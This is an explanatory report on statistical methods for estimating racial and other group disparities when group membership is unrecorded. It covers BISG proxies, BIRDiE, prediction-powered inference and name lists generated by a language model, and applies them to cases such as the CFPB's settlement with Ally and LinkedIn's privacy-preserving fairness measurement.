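Some errors are designed to be unrelated to the decision. Suppose each applicant tosses a coin in private, reports their true group if it lands heads, and otherwise picks an answer by a second toss. Three-quarters of the answers are then true, but nobody can tell which. For the lender who favours b, 52.5% of the applicants who answer a have loans, compared with 47.5% of those who answer b. Dividing this measured gap of 5 points by the factor of 0.5 gives a corrected gap of 10 points.

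These answers are hardly more accurate than labels based on address, which are right for 70% of the applicants and give a corrected gap of 115 points. The coin works because it has no connection with the lender. However, it doubles the standard error, which takes four times as many applicants to offset.

LinkedIn randomises the answers by computer, after its members have reported their race in a voluntary survey. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the rule. With k categories, the system keeps the true answer with probability

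e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and replaces it with each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). A smaller ε gives more privacy and more errors. LinkedIn uses six categories and sets ε to 4.5, so it changes 5.26% of answers. The purpose is to prevent anyone from working out a member's answer by comparing repeated measurements.

Even so few changes can matter for a small group. If a group makes up 1% of those who answer, slightly more than half of the people recorded in it after randomisation belong to other groups. Without a correction, its measured gap with everyone else would shrink by about half. LinkedIn can easily correct this part of the error because it knows the probabilities exactly. Zhu and colleagues propose adding random errors to the predictions of proxy models for the same reason, but the auditor then knows only the added errors, not the model's own.

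### Labelled people alone, or combined with predictions

An auditor with a random labelled subsample can ignore the proxies and compute the gap from the people whose group is known. The estimate is statistically unbiased but can be very imprecise. With 1,000 labelled applicants, 10% of them from group b, and approval rates of 60% and 42%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 100 members of b. The auditor would need about 26,000 labelled people to narrow the interval to ±2 points.

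*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), an audit by a health technology company, compares the error rates of prior authorisation software across groups. *Prior authorisation* is a health plan's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. When the analysis was restricted to people with complete data, one comparison by race had an interval from −4.5 to 5.2 points and another from −12.7 to 4.2, both too wide to show whether the difference was within the company's tolerance.

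The auditor can narrow the interval without giving up the guarantee by also using the predictions for everyone else. Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods that do this. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a version called Predict-Then-Debias, which suits this problem because the missing variable can be a characteristic such as race instead of the outcome. Applied to the gap, it is

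corrected gap = predicted gap among the unlabelled + (true gap among the labelled − predicted gap among the labelled).

Suppose an auditor predicts each applicant's group from their neighbourhood and measures a gap of 46 points among the unlabelled applicants. Among the labelled applicants, the same method gives a gap of 44 points, but the true gap is 9. The predictions overstate that gap by 35 points, so the auditor subtracts 35 from 46 and reports 11. The prediction errors can depend on the decision in any way, because the 35-point difference includes their combined effect on the gap. The proxy model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated either.

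Accuracy still affects how much the predictions help. A tuned version multiplies both predicted gaps by a number chosen to make the variance as small as possible. If the auditor labels a random share π of the population, then in large samples

variance with predictions / variance with labels alone = 1 − (1 − π) × ρ².

Here ρ is the correlation between each person's influence on the true gap and their influence on the predicted gap. The ratio never exceeds 1, so in large samples the tuned estimate is at least as precise as an estimate from the labelled people alone.

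For the 93.5% accurate proxy model, ρ² is about 0.45. With 1,000 labelled applicants among 100,000, the interval narrows from ±10.2 points to ±7.6, as if the auditor had labelled 1,800 people. In the two-neighbourhood example with addresses alone, ρ² is only 0.16, and the interval narrows from ±6.2 to ±5.7. Without tuning, it would widen to ±6.4, so adding poor predictions this way can be worse than leaving them out.

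Kluger and colleagues tested the method on house prices, income, road density and night-time lights, predicting the last two from satellite images. In each simulation, they labelled 1,500 of 40,000 places. Estimates from the predictions alone consistently overstated the effect of night-time lights. Estimates from the labelled places alone were right on average but varied so much that they were sometimes less accurate than those from the predictions. The combined estimate had almost no bias and varied less. Kluger and colleagues compute confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples labelled and unlabelled records together.

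Fairness audits have used the same idea when groups are known but outcomes are missing. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, audited medical models using a small set of patients with expert-confirmed diagnoses and a much larger set without them. Predicting the missing diagnoses cut the variance by about half compared with using the confirmed ones alone. They warn that an earlier method, which relied on a specific statistical model, could give very precise but biased answers if that model was wrong. Their method avoids this problem. A similar reduction in variance when race is missing would depend on how well the proxies predict race.

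### Choosing whom to label

If most of the uncertainty comes from group b, the auditor should label more people who probably belong to it. In the example with a 10% minority, suppose the auditor labels 500 people whom the proxy model puts in b and 500 whom it puts in a. The first 500 include about 320 members of b. The interval narrows from ±10.2 points to ±8.3. Without this targeting, getting to ±8.3 would take about 1,500 labels.

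The auditor has to weight the results, because these 1,000 people don't represent the applicants. A fifth of b's members have the label a, and only about 11 of them are in the sample. Leaving those 11 out would make the estimate look more precise, but it would bring back the bias of the thresholded estimator.

Kluger and colleagues' method allows such designs if the auditor knows each person's probability of selection and everyone has some chance of being selected. The probability can depend on the prediction, the decision or anything else the auditor has on file, but not on the person's unknown group. The method weights each labelled person by the inverse of that probability.

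A more elaborate approach is active learning, in which the auditor uses the labels collected so far to decide whom to label next. Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, note that Awasthi recommended it in an earlier study.

Research under the similar name of active auditing addresses a different problem. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) studies how to estimate the demographic parity gap with as few queries to the model as possible, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends this to the largest gap among several groups. In the newer paper, the protected attribute is one of the inputs, so the auditor already knows everyone's group and wants to limit the number of decisions requested from the model. An auditor of past loans, who already has all the decisions, instead wants to limit the number of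 group labels to collect.

### When people choose whether to disclose

Labelled people are often volunteers, so the auditor doesn't know their probability of selection. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) studies how to monitor hiring algorithms with data that applicants donate, and distinguishes three possible reasons for missing answers. Disclosure might be unrelated to anything, which the paper calls nearly impossible. It might depend only on facts the auditor can see, such as education, in which case weighting can correct for it. Or it might depend on the protected attribute itself.

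If the chance of answering depends only on the attribute, the gap among the labelled people is not biased. Suppose members of b are half as likely to answer as members of a, but approved and refused members of b answer equally often. The labelled sample then has too few members of b but still gives the right approval rate for them. Combining this sample with predictions can make the estimate worse. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the labelled people would give the true gap of 18 points. The predicted gap among them would be only 8.3 points, compared with 11.1 among all applicants, because they include fewer members of b. An untuned correction would add the 9.7-point difference between the true and predicted gaps in the labelled sample to 11.1, giving 20.8 points.

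Disclosure that depends on both group and decision is worse. Fabris and colleagues point out that people who expect a refusal may be especially reluctant to state their race, fearing it will count against them. They cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were more uncomfortable than white patients.

Suppose that, at the lender who favours b, a quarter of b's refused applicants disclose their group and half of all other applicants do. Among those who disclose, the approval rate is 55% for a, which is the true rate, but 62% for b, whose true rate is 45%. The measured gap is −7 points, so the lender appears to favour b overall. Neither more volunteers nor weighting by neighbourhood would correct this, because refused members of b would still be underrepresented.

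Osoba and colleagues report that when LinkedIn tried to reweight its survey, the results had the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate, and each new system would have needed its own adjustment. The company instead uses the survey answers together with BISG probabilities.

When disclosure may depend on the attribute, *Co-designing for Compliance* suggests bounds or a sensitivity analysis. For the lender above, the auditor could assume that approved members of b are *r* times as likely to disclose as refused ones, and divide b's odds of approval by *r*. An *r* of 1 leaves the gap at −7 points, 1.5 gives 3 points, and 2 gives the true 10. The auditor cannot tell which *r* is right from the voluntary answers, but could find out by surveying a random sample of those who did not answer, if enough of them reply.

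## Correcting with surnames as an instrument

Auditors often don't know anyone's true group and can't survey people to find out. Surnames can make up for the missing labels if they are related to race, and related to the decision only through race. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. Cory McCartan, Robin Fisher, Jacob Goldin, Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai built a method on this idea, called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*.

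### What BIRDiE assumes

BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the decision among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other traits included in the model. In an example from McCartan and colleagues, this means that white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas in the same area are equally likely to register as Democrats. The weighted estimator instead requires white and Black voters named Smith in the same area to be equally likely to register as Democrats, which is much harder to believe.

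Non-differential error would also rule out any link between place and decision within a race. BIRDiE allows such a link, so it can be used for a lender that approves more people in rich neighbourhoods. Its assumption and independence given the proxies can also both hold when there is a true gap. They both hold for the lender who looks only at income, as long as surnames are unrelated to income within each neighbourhood.

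The weighted estimator suits some decisions better than BIRDiE does. A manager who reads job applications may see names and addresses but not race, and may react to the names. If the proxy model uses everything the manager sees, the weighted estimator has no statistical bias, while BIRDiE's assumption fails. If someone removes the names before the manager reads the applications, BIRDiE's assumption becomes plausible.

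### Two surnames in one neighbourhood

In the two-neighbourhood example, the high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b. Suppose all 100 have the surname Archer or Barlow.

| Surname | Applicants | Probability of belonging to a | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | 60 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Barlow | 40 | 0.4 | 76% |

The auditor gets the probabilities from BISG and the approval rates from the lender's file. If surname doesn't matter within a group, each surname's approval rate is a mixture of the same two unknown rates. Writing μ(a) and μ(b) for the groups' rates in this neighbourhood gives

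0.9 × μ(a) + 0.1 × μ(b) = 71,

0.4 × μ(a) + 0.6 × μ(b) = 76.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5 × (μ(a) − μ(b)) = −5, so a's rate is 10 points below b's. The rates are therefore 70% and 80%, which match the true rates. With the same probabilities, the weighted estimator gives 72.1% and 75%, a difference of only 2.9 points.

The same calculation in the low-income neighbourhood gives 20% for a and 30% for b. Since 70% of a and 30% of b live in the high-income neighbourhood, the overall rates are 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55% for a and 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45% for b. The gap is 10 points, which is correct, whereas the weighted estimator gives 16 points even with surnames added.

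The auditor solves the equations separately for each neighbourhood because solving them for everyone at once would attribute the effect of living in a rich neighbourhood to group membership. The linear estimator applies the same mixture equation to everyone at once, and with these surnames it gives a gap of about 40 points.

With more groups, the equation for surname s in place g is

P(Y = 1 | s, g) = Σ P(u | s, g) × P(Y = 1 | u, g),

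where the sum runs over every group u. Six racial groups mean six unknown rates in each place, so the auditor needs at least six surnames with sufficiently different racial make-ups. Real data usually contain far more. Surnames missing from the census table don't help, because BISG usually falls back on the neighbourhood's racial make-up for all of them, so they all produce the same equation.

The calculation magnifies chance errors. In the example, it doubles any error in the difference between the Archers' and Barlows' approval rates, because their probabilities of belonging to group a differ by only 0.5. With 100 applicants, the standard error of the estimated difference between groups a and b is about 18 percentage points, twice what it would be if the auditor knew everyone's group. The calculation can also give impossible results, such as an approval rate of 105% for group b if 36 of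 the 40 Barlows happened to get loans.

### The full model

BIRDiE avoids impossible rates by treating the unknown rates as probabilities in a Bayesian model. It takes the BISG probabilities as given and adds a model of how the decision depends on race and place. The 2024 version of the paper describes three options. The simplest assumes that each race's rate is the same everywhere. The most flexible, called the saturated model, estimates a separate rate for each race in each place, but it becomes unreliable where there are few people. The researchers generally recommend a compromise called the mixed-effects model, which lets rates vary by place but pulls those based on little data towards the overall pattern.

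They fit the model with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first updates each person's race probabilities using the decision that person received and the current estimates of the groups' rates. The second re-estimates the rates, using the updated probabilities as weights. In the example, an auditor could start from the weighted estimates of 72.1% and 75%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved Barlow belongs to group a then falls from 0.40 to 0.39. This changes the rates slightly, and the algorithm repeats both steps until the rates settle at 70% and 80% and the approved Barlow's probability is 0.37.

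These final probabilities take the decision into account, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' method does, but BIRDiE needs no labelled records to produce them. Applying the weighted estimator to them gives the same rates as BIRDiE.

The algorithm is fast. On a sample of one million voters, the saturated model took at most 6.9 seconds on a laptop and the mixed-effects model took 22.6 seconds. The algorithm doesn't produce a margin of error, but the researchers provide a slower sampling method that produces one for the simpler models. They note that in large samples, bias from even small violations of the assumptions matters more than sampling error.

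### Party registration in North Carolina

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's October 2022 voter file, which records most voters' race and party. They hid the recorded race, predicted it from surname and county with BISG, and estimated how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than white voters do.

| Method | Estimated difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
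| Recorded race | 54.6 |
| Weighted estimator | 16.8 |
| Most probable label | 26.5 |
| BIRDiE, saturated | 48.9 |
| BIRDiE, mixed-effects | 48.8 |

The weighted estimate was 37.8 points too low and the mixed-effects estimate was 5.8 points too low, so the mixed-effects model reduced the error by about 85%. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as "up to 84%".) Solving the equations by ordinary regression within each county worked almost as well.

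The 2024 version predicted race from the voter's census block instead of the county, which raised the share of correct labels from 76.2% to 79.6%. This improved the weighted estimate to 24.1 points, but the mixed-effects estimate hardly changed, at 48.5. An auditor who uses BIRDiE therefore gains little from more precise addresses, at least for this outcome.

Party registration is an especially favourable test for BIRDiE, because Black and white voters in the same county register very differently. If a lender treated neighbours of different races alike, BIRDiE could not improve much on the weighted estimator.

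Comparisons on other outcomes are less clear. McCartan and colleagues cite a 2024 version of *Imputing Race* as finding that BIRDiE outperformed other methods. In the 2026 version, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez conclude that no single method dominates and that the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

BIRDiE can also compare people who share a further trait, such as borrowers with similar credit scores. The auditor treats the decision and the score band as one combined outcome. This requires that scores, like decisions, be unrelated to surname among people of the same race in the same place.

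### When surnames carry more than race

Surnames can reveal ancestry, religion or class within a racial group, as the surname Gupta does among Asian Americans. If such differences affect the decision, BIRDiE attributes their effect to race.

Even a small difference can hide the gap between groups. Suppose Barlows in the high-income neighbourhood are poorer than Archers of the same group, and the lender approves them 5 points less often. The Barlows' overall approval rate falls from 76% to 71%, the same as the Archers'. The equations then give 71% for both groups, although the true rates are about 69% for group a and 76% for group b.

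People may also react to the names themselves. A loan officer might treat a Black applicant with a distinctively Black name worse than one called Smith, or a political campaign might use surnames to decide whom to contact. The 2024 version warns that first names may be more closely related to class than surnames are, because parents choose them, so adding first names can improve the predictions while making the assumption less plausible.

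McCartan and colleagues suggest a way to check the assumption. If it holds, the model's errors should be unrelated to the ancestry associated with a surname. They used 1930 census records and about 3,000 Asian surnames sorted by origin to divide most of the surnames in the North Carolina file into nine groups. One group contained names common among families long established in the United States, such as Smith, Williams and Brown. Voters with these names registered as Republicans more often than the model predicted from race and county, while voters with names typical of later European immigrants did so less often than predicted. Many of the correlations between surname group and model error were statistically significant, but most were only about 0.01.

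If the check finds a problem, the auditor can add the surname group to the model. This weakens the assumption, because surname must then be unrelated to the decision only among people whose names suggest similar ancestry. In North Carolina, adding the group changed the estimated registration rates by 1.0 point on average and by at most 3.6 points.

The researchers conclude that violations of the assumption were probably minor. But adding the surname groups hardly changed the results, so the estimated Black–white difference was still off by almost 6 points. That error may come from inaccurate BISG probabilities or from something other than ancestry that surnames are linked to, such as class. In most audits, the true gap is unknown, so the auditor would not see this error. The 2024 version therefore recommends checking the estimates against a small random survey that asks people their race.

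The check also cannot detect every violation. If richer members of a group have surnames that are less typical of the group, the relation between surname and decision can look just like a larger or smaller racial gap. The estimated gap would then be wrong even though the model fits the data well.

### Who claims the mortgage interest deduction

US homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income only if they itemise their deductions, and about 90% of taxpayers have not itemised since a 2017 tax law took effect. The Treasury estimated the deduction's cost at about $25 billion in 2019. Critics argue that it mainly benefits white families, but tax returns don't record race, and researchers are not allowed to link the Treasury's data to individual census records to find out.

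McCartan and colleagues applied BIRDiE to a random sample of about 17.1 million returns, 10% of those for 2019. They predicted the main filer's race from surname and ZIP code area, or from surname alone for the roughly 3.4 million returns whose addresses they could not locate. They let claim rates vary across areas of about 100,000 people each.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
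| Share who claimed the deduction | 10.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Average deduction among claimants | $13,500 | $9,700 | $13,000 | $17,300 |
| Average deduction among all filers | $1,400 | $600 | $600 | $2,100 |

White filers claimed the deduction 4.1 percentage points more often than Black filers and 6.0 points more often than Hispanic filers. To see how much home ownership explained these gaps, the researchers calculated how often each group would claim if its mortgage holders claimed as often as white mortgage holders. Black filers' lower rate of home ownership explained their lower claim rate. Hispanic filers claimed 2.5 points less often than this calculation predicted, and Asian filers claimed more often than predicted.

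Nobody can compare these estimates with the true rates, as was possible in North Carolina. The estimates for the Asian category are probably the least reliable, because it combines groups with different surnames and incomes.

### A regression for credit approval

Fisher and colleagues developed a simpler version for lenders in 2025, without a Bayesian model or separate rates for each place. It regresses the decision on the predicted probabilities of all the racial groups at once, which extends the linear estimator to more than two groups. The coefficients are the estimated approval rates. A maximum likelihood version keeps these rates between 0 and 1.

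The regression is provably consistent, meaning its estimates approach the true approval rates as the sample grows. This requires calibrated probabilities, enough variation in them to tell the groups apart, and a decision unrelated to the proxies within each race. If the proxies include addresses, the last condition is stronger than BIRDiE's, because the decision must also be unrelated to address. Predicting race from surname alone removes this added requirement but makes the estimates less precise.

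Their simulations show why place matters. They invented five racial groups that tended to live in different places. They then changed the approval rate in one place for people of every race. When the change was about 30 points, the regression did worse than either labels or weights.

Another test of the method used the Los Angeles mortgage applications, with random surnames drawn for the applicants 10,000 times. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with the weighted estimator to 2.2 with the regression. But random surnames meet the method's assumption automatically, so the result provides little evidence about whether real surnames would.

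The improvement also combines two changes, because Fisher and colleagues both replaced the weighted estimator and adjusted BISG's starting racial mix to reflect mortgage applicants' high incomes. Hispanic people make up 45.1% of the area's population but only 17.4% of applicants, and the adjustment lowered their assumed share to 26.0%. It moved the Asian share slightly in the wrong direction, from 16.8% to 15.9%, when the correct figure was 31.4%. Yet the regression did better with the adjusted mix than with the applicants' actual mix, which suggests that some errors offset each other.

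### Name lists instead of surname tables

BIRDiE needs group probabilities for each surname, but few countries publish a table for calculating them. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with a list of names typical of each group, which a language model can write.

The method first converts names into numerical vectors and trains a model to predict which list a name belongs on. It then sorts names with similar predictions into clusters. It estimates how common each cluster is within each group from another set of mixture equations, which use places instead of surnames. In the two-neighbourhood example, 60% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 37% in the low-income one are called Archer. The auditor knows that members of a make up 70% of the first neighbourhood and 30% of the second. If the name is equally common among members of a in both places, and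 likewise for b, the two equations imply that about 77% of a and 20% of b are called Archer. Bayes' rule then gives an Archer in the high-income neighbourhood a probability of 0.9 of belonging to a, as before.

A poor list makes the probabilities less informative but doesn't necessarily bias them, because the local group shares correct for names on the wrong list. For example, the language model's Asian list includes Lee, although most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black.

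Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina, using lists of up to 1,000 surnames per group generated by Gemini 3.0 Flash. They used BIRDiE to estimate the Democratic share of each racial group in each county, with probabilities from either ℓBISG or ordinary BISG. For white voters, the typical errors with ℓBISG and BISG were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. For Black voters, the error with ℓBISG was 0.4 points larger in Florida and 1.0 point smaller in North Carolina. For Asian voters, it was larger in both states, by 0.7 and 1.6 points. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a surname on the Asian list were Asian. Adding first names reduced the errors in most cases, despite the concern that first names reveal class.

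The researchers tested the method on religious groups in Lebanon, which allocates seats in parliament by sect but has not held a census since 1932. They used the 2018 voter registry, which records the sect of about 3.7 million people, and had the language model list surnames for the seven largest sects. They then estimated what share of each sect's voters in each district were born in 1985 or later. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted sect from place alone. For Shia voters, the method reduced the error by 82%, from 5.8 points to 1.1. For Roman Catholics, who share many surnames with larger Christian sects, the error from place alone was 10.1 points, and the method reduced it by 54%.

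Surnames sometimes identified ancestry rather than religion. Among voters whose predicted probability of being Armenian Orthodox was about 0.98, only 75% were Armenian Orthodox. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants.

In the Lebanese test, the researchers took each town's mix of sects from the registry itself, an advantage that an auditor might not have. If nobody knows the local shares, the method can estimate them from how often listed names occur in each place, but the quality of the lists then matters much more, because people from one group must not have names on another group's list.

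Chasalow and colleagues tried this on the 1900 US census. They assumed they knew how many Asian residents each county had, but not how many were Chinese or Japanese. Of the people with a surname on the Chinese list, 81% were not Asian, because names such as Law and Hay are also English or Scottish. But only 0.4% of non-Asian people had a name on that list, so the violation was small. They then estimated what share of Chinese workers in each county had jobs in the top quarter of a socioeconomic index. The typical error was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 8.5 when they used the true number of Chinese residents in each county.

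## Use by regulators and companies, and objections to inferring the attribute

In December 2013, Ally Financial and its bank agreed to pay $98 million to settle claims that Black, Hispanic and Asian car buyers had paid more for their loans than similar white buyers. Ally did not know its borrowers' race, so the CFPB and the Justice Department had predicted it with BISG. The case started a long argument about whether such predictions can support a legal claim.

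### The Ally case

Ally lent through more than 12,000 car dealers. It set a minimum interest rate, based on risk, for each application it approved. The dealer could add a markup of up to 2 or 2.5 percentage points, depending on the loan, and Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. The agencies objected to the dealers' discretion over the markup.

They examined more than 800,000 contracts that Ally had bought in the year to March 2012. As the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) describes, they put the BISG probabilities directly into their models of the markup instead of assigning each borrower to a single group. They estimated that Black borrowers paid 29 basis points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 20 more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 22 more. By their count, about 235,000 borrowers had overpaid. The average cost over the life of the loan was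 more than $300 for Black borrowers and more than $200 for the other two groups.

Of the $98 million Ally agreed to pay, $80 million was compensation and $18 million was a penalty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013). Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a statement quoted in American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*, it said its own analysis gave it no reason to believe there was measurable discrimination by dealers.

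Ally could keep the markups but had to test its loans for gaps every quarter, using the agencies' methods and controls unless they approved a change. If a group's gap for the year was statistically significant and reached an agreed level, Ally had to compensate borrowers again. The court order lasted from 2013 to 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*.

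The CFPB explained its method in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), after dozens of members of Congress had asked for details. It tested BISG on 216,798 mortgage applications with reported race, but dropped 12% of them, nearly all because the surname was missing from the census table. Among the rest, BISG gave a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race 95% of the time. For American Indian and multiracial applicants, the probabilities were almost unrelated to reported race.

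The CFPB also explained that it did not use labels because a cut-off of 80% would have counted 8,314 Hispanic applicants when there were 11,073. It warned that cut-offs could make gaps look smaller, but the mortgage studies described earlier show that cut-offs can also make gaps look larger.

### Which criticisms the statistics support

The best-known attack is *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, which calls the method "junk science". It quotes at length from the CFPB's internal memos, many of them drafts. The committee did not formally adopt the report. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III* (2017) focuses on the legal arguments.

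One criticism was that BISG often misclassifies individuals. A lender had told the CFPB that the method identified only 18.9% of its Black mortgage applicants, and that only 54% of the people it identified as Black were Black. But the CFPB did not use individual race labels to estimate the gaps, so these errors don't show that its estimates were wrong.

Individual errors matter when deciding whom to compensate, because no probability cut-off could include all the right people and exclude everyone else. Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, objected that the CFPB would probably contact many borrowers from outside the three groups. The CFPB's own mortgage figures support this objection. At a cut-off of 50%, 27% of the people labelled Black were not Black, and 40% of Black applicants were left out. At 80%, the figures were 11% and 61%.

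A second criticism was that BISG overcounts minority borrowers. In the CFPB's test, the probabilities added up to 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the true number, and Baines and Courchane had found a 41% overcount. In draft talking points, the CFPB replied that mortgage applicants are not typical of the population and that the overcount might be much smaller for other loans. The Republican staff answered that car buyers are not typical either, since 19% of Black households owned no vehicle, compared with 6.8% of white households. If the overcount were also 20% for car loans, the CFPB's estimate of 100,000 overcharged Black borrowers at Ally should have been about 83,000.

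Overcounting people does not necessarily exaggerate the gap, however. The CFPB published the predicted and reported numbers of Black applicants in each of ten bands of predicted probability. A regression of reported race on predicted probability across those bands has a slope of about 0.90. Dividing the linear estimator by this slope, the correction used in the tax-audit study, would make the estimated gap about 11% larger.

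The complaint that the CFPB's estimates were too high has more statistical support. Regressing the markup on BISG probabilities is the linear estimator, which overstates a gap if, within each race, people with a higher predicted probability pay more. Another car lender, which the House staff call Institution A, made this point to the CFPB in January 2013. It noted that 72% of its Black customers lived in census tracts where less than half the residents were Black, and argued that the regression relied too heavily on people in the most segregated areas. Its statistician, Bernard Siskin, whose firm also worked for the CFPB, in effect proposed the weighted estimator.

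In a draft memo that April, CFPB staff called both methods reasonable under different assumptions. They wrote that their own "may overestimate racial disparities" and that Siskin's "will almost certainly underestimate" them, and suggested treating his figure as a possible lower bound. The CFPB kept its regression, reasoning that the risk of understating the harm was at least as great as the risk of overstating it. The tax-audit researchers later worked out the conditions under which the true gap lies between the two estimates.

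In the CFPB's mortgage data, the weighted estimate of the gap between Black applicants and everyone else would be about half the linear estimate, whatever outcome is measured. If BISG predicted race equally well for Ally's borrowers, a linear estimate of 29 basis points would correspond to a weighted estimate of about 15. The true gap could be anywhere between the two, or outside that range if the covariances have opposite signs. In the mortgages Baines and Courchane studied, the gap by reported race was 53% of the linear estimate, so 29 is better treated as a high estimate than as a central one.

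The House staff also complained that the CFPB had not adjusted for credit scores and other factors. When Siskin adjusted only for the metropolitan area and whether the car was new or used, Institution A's gaps almost disappeared. In a 2014 memo about three other lenders, CFPB staff reported that adjusting for credit tier, new or used status and loan length roughly halved the gaps for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The gaps for Asian borrowers stayed the same or grew.

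This dispute would have arisen even if everyone's race had been known. The staff give the example of two dealers who each treat all their customers alike. One adds 250 basis points and has mostly Hispanic customers, and the other adds nothing and has mostly white customers. A lender that buys both dealers' loans has a gap of 150 basis points. That gap is real, and whether the lender should be held responsible for it is a legal question. When race is predicted, adjusting for location also removes some of the overstatement that arises when everyone in a mostly Black area pays more, along with any part of the true gap that arises the same way.

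No court ruled on any of this in Ally's case. According to the House staff, every such case the CFPB had brought against an indirect car lender by late 2015 had ended without a trial. Ally also had unusual reasons to settle, because it needed the Federal Reserve's approval by December 24, 2013 to keep its insurance and used-car businesses, and a finding of discrimination would have put that approval at risk. The settlement amount is therefore poor evidence of the size of the gap. Institution A, which had measured gaps similar to Ally's, signed a confidential agreement, a draft of which set aside $22 million for borrowers.

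Congress later passed a resolution disapproving the CFPB's guidance on car lending, and the president signed it on May 21, 2018, according to a notice the CFPB attached to its Ally announcement. The resolution cancelled the guidance but left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unchanged.

### How LinkedIn keeps race and outcomes apart

When a company measures its own gaps, its staff could use a table of customers' predicted race for other purposes, such as advertising. The CFPB did not have this problem. Badrinarayanan and colleagues designed LinkedIn's system so that no team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and outcome together. A privacy team holds the race data, and a product team holds the outcomes of the system under test.

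The privacy team first prepares six race probabilities for each member. It uses BISG for most members and randomised survey answers for those who gave them. It then caps every probability at 0.825 and spreads the excess randomly over the other categories, so that nobody can tell a survey answer from a prediction.

The cap protects privacy but distorts the measured gap. Suppose LinkedIn knew every member's race and members fell into two groups of equal size. Capping would then put at least 17.5% of each person's weight in the wrong group, which would shrink the measured gap by at least 35%. The real effect should be much smaller, because the cap applies only to survey answers and about a tenth of the BISG predictions.

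Next, the teams match their records without revealing member numbers. Each team encrypts the member numbers in its list with a secret key, and the other team encrypts them again with its own key. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so a member has the same doubly encrypted number in both lists. The product team shuffles the privacy team's list before returning it. The privacy team deletes its original list, and can then join the two encrypted lists and discard the encrypted numbers.

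The privacy team now has a table of race probabilities without names, next to outcomes that only the product team can decrypt. The encryption lets the privacy team multiply the encrypted outcomes by known weights and add them up, which is all the weighted estimator requires. The privacy team then sends the product team one encrypted total for each racial category. The product team decrypts the totals to learn the group results, without ever seeing any member's race probabilities.

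LinkedIn keeps only the group results. Its rules require approval and a minimum number of records for each new measurement. They also forbid repeating a measurement with only a few members changed, because the difference between the results could reveal something about those members. Members can opt out.

In a demonstration, the team estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. An earlier LinkedIn analysis that used only survey answers found shares of 34.6% and 33.4%, a gap of 1.2 points. The two samples represent different populations, so neither gap can be used to confirm the other. The team had not yet corrected its results for the randomised answers and listed better measures of uncertainty as future work.

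### Meta, Airbnb and insurers

In 2022, Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements and then built its Variance Reduction System. The system compares the demographic makeup of the people who have seen an advertisement with that of the audience eligible to see it, then adjusts later delivery to reduce the difference. It predicts race with BISG and calculates on encrypted data.

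Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe how the two designs differ. Meta uses outside organisations to help collect encrypted survey answers, while both parties to LinkedIn's calculation belong to LinkedIn. Meta adds random noise to the final totals, which hides whether a particular person saw the advertisement. LinkedIn adds the noise to each survey answer, which gives stronger privacy but less accurate results.

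Meta's system also uses its measurements to adjust who sees an advertisement. If the BISG estimate of an audience's racial mix is wrong, Meta may steer the advertisement towards the wrong people, or stop adjusting while a true gap remains.

Airbnb measures how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races. An outside partner estimates guests' race, and Airbnb protects the tables it shares by making each person's record indistinguishable from several others.

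In 2021, Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination through insurers' data and algorithms. In 2023, its insurance division proposed a rule that would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and test for differences in approvals and premiums.

### The law in late 2026

The CFPB would not bring the Ally case today, because the case relied on disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include this doctrine (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The CFPB (2026) then amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

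The amendment removed a passage about an "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The centre argues that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

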